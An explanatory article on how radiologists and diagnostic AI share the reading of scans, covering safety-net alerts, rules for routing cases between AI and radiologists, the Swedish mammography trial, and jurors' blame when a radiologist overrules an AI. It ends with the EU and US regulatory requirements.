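Some hospitals show the AI's result only when it could change the outcome. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German study in which radiologists could use software with a "safety net". If a radiologist called a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

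Among 260,739 women screened with the software, the alert appeared for 2,233, fewer than one in 100. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were similar. Mammograms with an alert took longer to read, with a median of 99 seconds, but so few women had one that the alerts added little to total reading time.

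Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, so they neither followed every alert nor ignored them all. We don't know whether they accepted the right ones, because nobody systematically tested the women whose alerts they rejected. Radiologists also decided when to use the software, so the adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups.

Besides providing the safety net, the software tagged 59% of the mammograms as "normal" before anyone read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on mammograms with neither a tag nor an alert. The radiologists may have been saving time on easy images or searching less carefully because of the tag.

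Software can also check for missed cancers after two radiologists have read a mammogram, as in one of the screening programmes described earlier. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives another example, ScreenTrustCAD, in which neither radiologist saw the AI's result, so their first readings remained independent. A high AI score sent the case to a consensus conference, where radiologists reconsidered it together rather than alone. This too found more cancers than ordinary double reading.

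AI used as a safety net adds less when several people have already checked the scan. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covered 3,902 head CTs, the first radiologist missed 24 bleeds that at least one of three AI systems flagged. A second radiologist found 16 of those, leaving eight that neither radiologist had found.

It also works badly if the software's findings differ too often from the radiologist's. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared AI output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found at least one discrepancy in 546 of them (84%). A specialist who reviewed the discrepancies sided with the report in all but two scans. The specialist may have favoured a colleague's report, but alerts for every discrepancy would still have interrupted radiologists on most scans for very little benefit.

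### The rule that sends each case to a person, the AI or both

Agarwal and colleagues used the data from their chest X-ray experiment to work out which cases should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI. The AI can score every scan at almost no cost, so their rule uses that score to choose the option with the lowest total:

total cost = cost of one missed finding × expected decision loss + cost of the radiologist's time

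The decision loss counts a missed finding as 1 and a false alarm as about half, in line with the radiologists' own recommendations. The radiologist's time costs $10 per patient, with or without AI, since assistance saved no time in the experiment. Here is an invented example in which a missed finding costs $1,000:

| Who decides | Total cost when the AI's score is 3% | Total cost when the AI's score is 40% |
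|---|---|---|
| AI alone | **$30** | $300 |
| Radiologist alone | $60 | **$210** |
| Radiologist with AI, making the usual errors | $50 | $240 |
| Radiologist with AI, combining the evidence correctly | $35 | $160 |

At a score of 3%, the AI calls the scan clear and misses a finding in three of every 100 such scans, at an average cost of $30. AI assistance helps the radiologist at this score, but the AI alone is cheaper and more accurate than the assisted radiologist. At 40%, the AI is too uncertain to decide alone, and radiologists do worse when they see its score because they tend to count the same evidence twice. Assisted reading is therefore not the best choice at either score, although it would be at 40% if the radiologist combined the evidence correctly.

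Based on the experimental results, the AI should decide almost every case involving cloudy areas in the lungs if a missed finding costs less than $100, because a radiologist's time then costs more than the errors it prevents. When a missed finding is expensive enough, the rule sends 51% of cases to a radiologist, most of them without AI. This saves $4.90 of the $10 spent on each patient and leads to better decisions than having radiologists read every scan. Very few scans had AI scores above 80%, so the analysis provides little evidence about which option is best for them.

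If radiologists updated their beliefs correctly, the rule would send many more cases to assisted readers. Even then, it would leave 21% of cases to the AI alone if a missed finding cost $10,000. The result therefore counts against assisted reading as these radiologists did it, and could change with better training or a different display.

The rule also considers one finding at a time. On a real chest X-ray, the scores might mean that one finding can be left to the AI but another needs a radiologist. The radiologist would then have to open the scan anyway, which would reduce the saving.

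A study of fractures gives some support to the idea that radiologists assisted by a strong AI system can add little to what it achieves alone. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, the AI alone was right in 94.1% of 1,143 cases, and radiologists who could consult it were right in 93.4%. In the 144 cases where they disagreed, the AI was right in 76 and the radiologists in 68. However, these figures imply that the study counted every case on which they agreed as correct, so it could not detect errors they shared.

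### Division of labour and its problems

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in a 2025 commentary that radiologists and AI should have separate responsibilities. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes their three models:

- The AI works first, for example by collecting the relevant clinical history, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
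- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

Rajpurkar expects hospitals to combine the models. A trauma centre might have AI read chest X-rays first at night and radiologists read first when they are teaching.

The first two models divide the work, but the radiologist still has to decide how much to rely on the AI. A radiologist who receives an AI summary of the patient's history has to decide whether to believe it, and one who receives a drafted report has to check it for errors. Only dividing the cases moves the decision about reliance from the individual radiologist to the hospital.

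The best evidence for dividing cases comes from mammography. The German study simulated screening in which nobody read the mammograms tagged "normal". This would still have found about 17% more cancers than screening without AI, with 15% fewer recalls, but it would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, out of 1,679 in the AI group. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 examinations in which radiologists would have read only those the AI rated high-risk. This could have cut human readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Both results are calculated from past readings, so they don't show how radiologists would behave if cases were divided this way.

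Dividing cases could change radiologists' behaviour because the mammograms they receive are more likely to show cancer. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer and the AI removes 57% of the mammograms, almost all of them normal, the share with cancer among the rest rises to about 14 in 1,000. Radiologists who kept their old expectations would be too slow to suspect cancer. Those who knew that the AI had passed them a case might suspect cancer too readily, in which case the AI would have influenced them even though they hadn't seen its score. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such changes in expectations.

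Dividing cases also means that radiologists may not see the AI's confident errors. In the fracture study, radiologists found 37 fractures that the AI had missed. If the AI had been uncertain about those cases, a good rule would have sent them to a radiologist, but no rule based on the AI's score can do this for a case that the AI confidently scores as normal. Rajpurkar and Topol have not tested their proposed framework as a whole, and Rajpurkar co-founded a company that develops radiology AI.

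### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that a carefully designed arrangement can work comes from the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, which combined several of these ideas. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe its procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

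Radiologists could see the score from the start. For mammograms that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. They were instructed to recall women with scores in the highest 1%, except for obvious false alarms. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women, randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022:

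| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (generally over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers other than luminal A, a less aggressive type | 43 | 59 |

The trial's main purpose was to check that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which narrowly rules out a 20% increase but doesn't establish a decrease. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, held across age groups and levels of breast density, and came from invasive cancers. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, Lång and colleagues found that AI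 reduced the number of readings by 44.3%, from 83,231 to 46,345.

Parts of the procedure address problems seen in the reader experiments. Holding back the marks let radiologists search the whole image first. The rule about the highest 1% discouraged them from dismissing the AI's strongest warnings, and a second radiologist checked the cases where a miss was most likely.

But the trial compared two whole screening programmes, so it can't show which of these features helped or whether any radiologist's trust was well calibrated. The published results don't include how often radiologists accepted wrong marks or dismissed correct ones. The programme could have done better on average even if some radiologists relied too much on low scores and others ignored good advice.

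All 16 radiologists worked at one unit and used one AI system with one make of scanner, and 14 had more than five years' experience. The results may not apply to trainees or to a hospital that buys similar software and lets each radiologist decide how to use it.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

Reading order may also affect who is blamed for a missed diagnosis. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment that Bernstein and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people acted as jurors in a hypothetical malpractice case. The AI had correctly flagged bleeding on a brain CT, but the radiologist reported none and the patient was seriously harmed.

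Some participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already on screen. The others learned that the radiologist had read it first without the AI's result and then again with it. Nearly 75% of the first group found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% of the second. With about 140 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

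The radiologist's mistake and its consequences were the same in both versions, so the extra reading changed only how people judged the mistake. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see two readings as careful professional judgement and a single reading as passive deference to a machine. Deference can't fully explain the difference, because this radiologist had overruled the machine.

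AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment can't predict the outcome of real cases, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. It is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the disease too. Even in the more favourable version, about half the participants blamed the radiologist.

### When fear of blame increases reliance

A radiologist who fears being sued for overruling a correct AI finding may accept findings that are probably wrong. If a missed bleed is ten times as bad for patients as a false alarm, then by the formula given earlier, the radiologist should act on any probability above 1/11, or about 9%. The radiologist should therefore dismiss a flag that leaves the chance of bleeding at 5%.

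Now suppose that overruling a correct flag could also lead to a lawsuit, which the radiologist dreads as much as the harm to the patient. A miss then weighs 20 times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold falls to 1/21, just under 5%, and the radiologist accepts the flag. Of 100 patients with such flags, 95 would have unnecessary tests and five would have their bleeds caught. By the original weights, which exclude the lawsuit, the false alarms do almost twice as much harm as the five correct diagnoses do good.

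Here the radiologist over-relies on the AI even though they don't trust it too much. They may know exactly how unreliable the flag is and follow it anyway, so better information about the AI's accuracy would not solve the problem. The legal pressure is also uneven, because a patient who has an unnecessary scan is much less likely to sue than one whose bleed was missed.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate might help. Bernstein told AJMC that people in the team's other experiments were more sympathetic to radiologists when they knew it. In the teleradiology programme described earlier, only 21% of bleed flags were correct. A juror who knew that would have more reason to think a radiologist could reasonably overrule one.

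The *Nature Health* result gives radiologists a legal reason to read independently before seeing the AI's output, which could reduce anchoring. But if they do so mainly for legal protection, the first reading could become a quick formality. They might also be less willing to correct that reading, since a recorded correction would show that they had missed something the AI detected.

### What the rules require

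The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a medical device that needs outside assessment before sale, or a safety component of one. This covers much diagnostic imaging software. Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias and override them. Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

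The Act names automation bias but not automation neglect. A radiologist who dismissed every AI finding would be exercising the power to override, although patients could be worse off. Radiologists can also be aware of a bias without correcting it, so a hospital could meet the requirement while its radiologists still give AI the wrong weight.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act, which became law in 2024, originally set them to start on August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A more general duty to give staff adequate knowledge of AI took effect in February 2025, though the Commission also proposed softening it.

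A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Patients will be able to claim compensation from the maker of defective AI without proving negligence. This could shift some legal risk from radiologists to makers, but radiologists will still have a duty of care.

In the United States, the FDA regulates the device and leaves the practice of medicine largely to state law and the courts. Its guidance, revised in January 2026, exempts some decision-support software from device rules, but not software that analyses medical images. In 2021, the FDA and regulators in Canada and Britain advised makers to consider how the person and AI perform together, not just how the model performs. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommended that makers explain to users how well an AI device performs, what its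 known limitations are and how it fits into their work. None of these documents covers when a radiologist should overrule a particular finding.

Radiology societies mostly give advice on choosing and supervising AI. In a 2024 joint statement, five societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand called for rigorous evaluation before use and monitoring afterwards. An expert panel of the European Cancer Prevention Organization went further on mammography, concluding in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the Swedish trial confirms a role for AI-supported reading in future screening. According to *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, the Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 guidance recommends more research on how AI affects readers' decisions, especially in difficult cases where the reader and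 the AI disagree.
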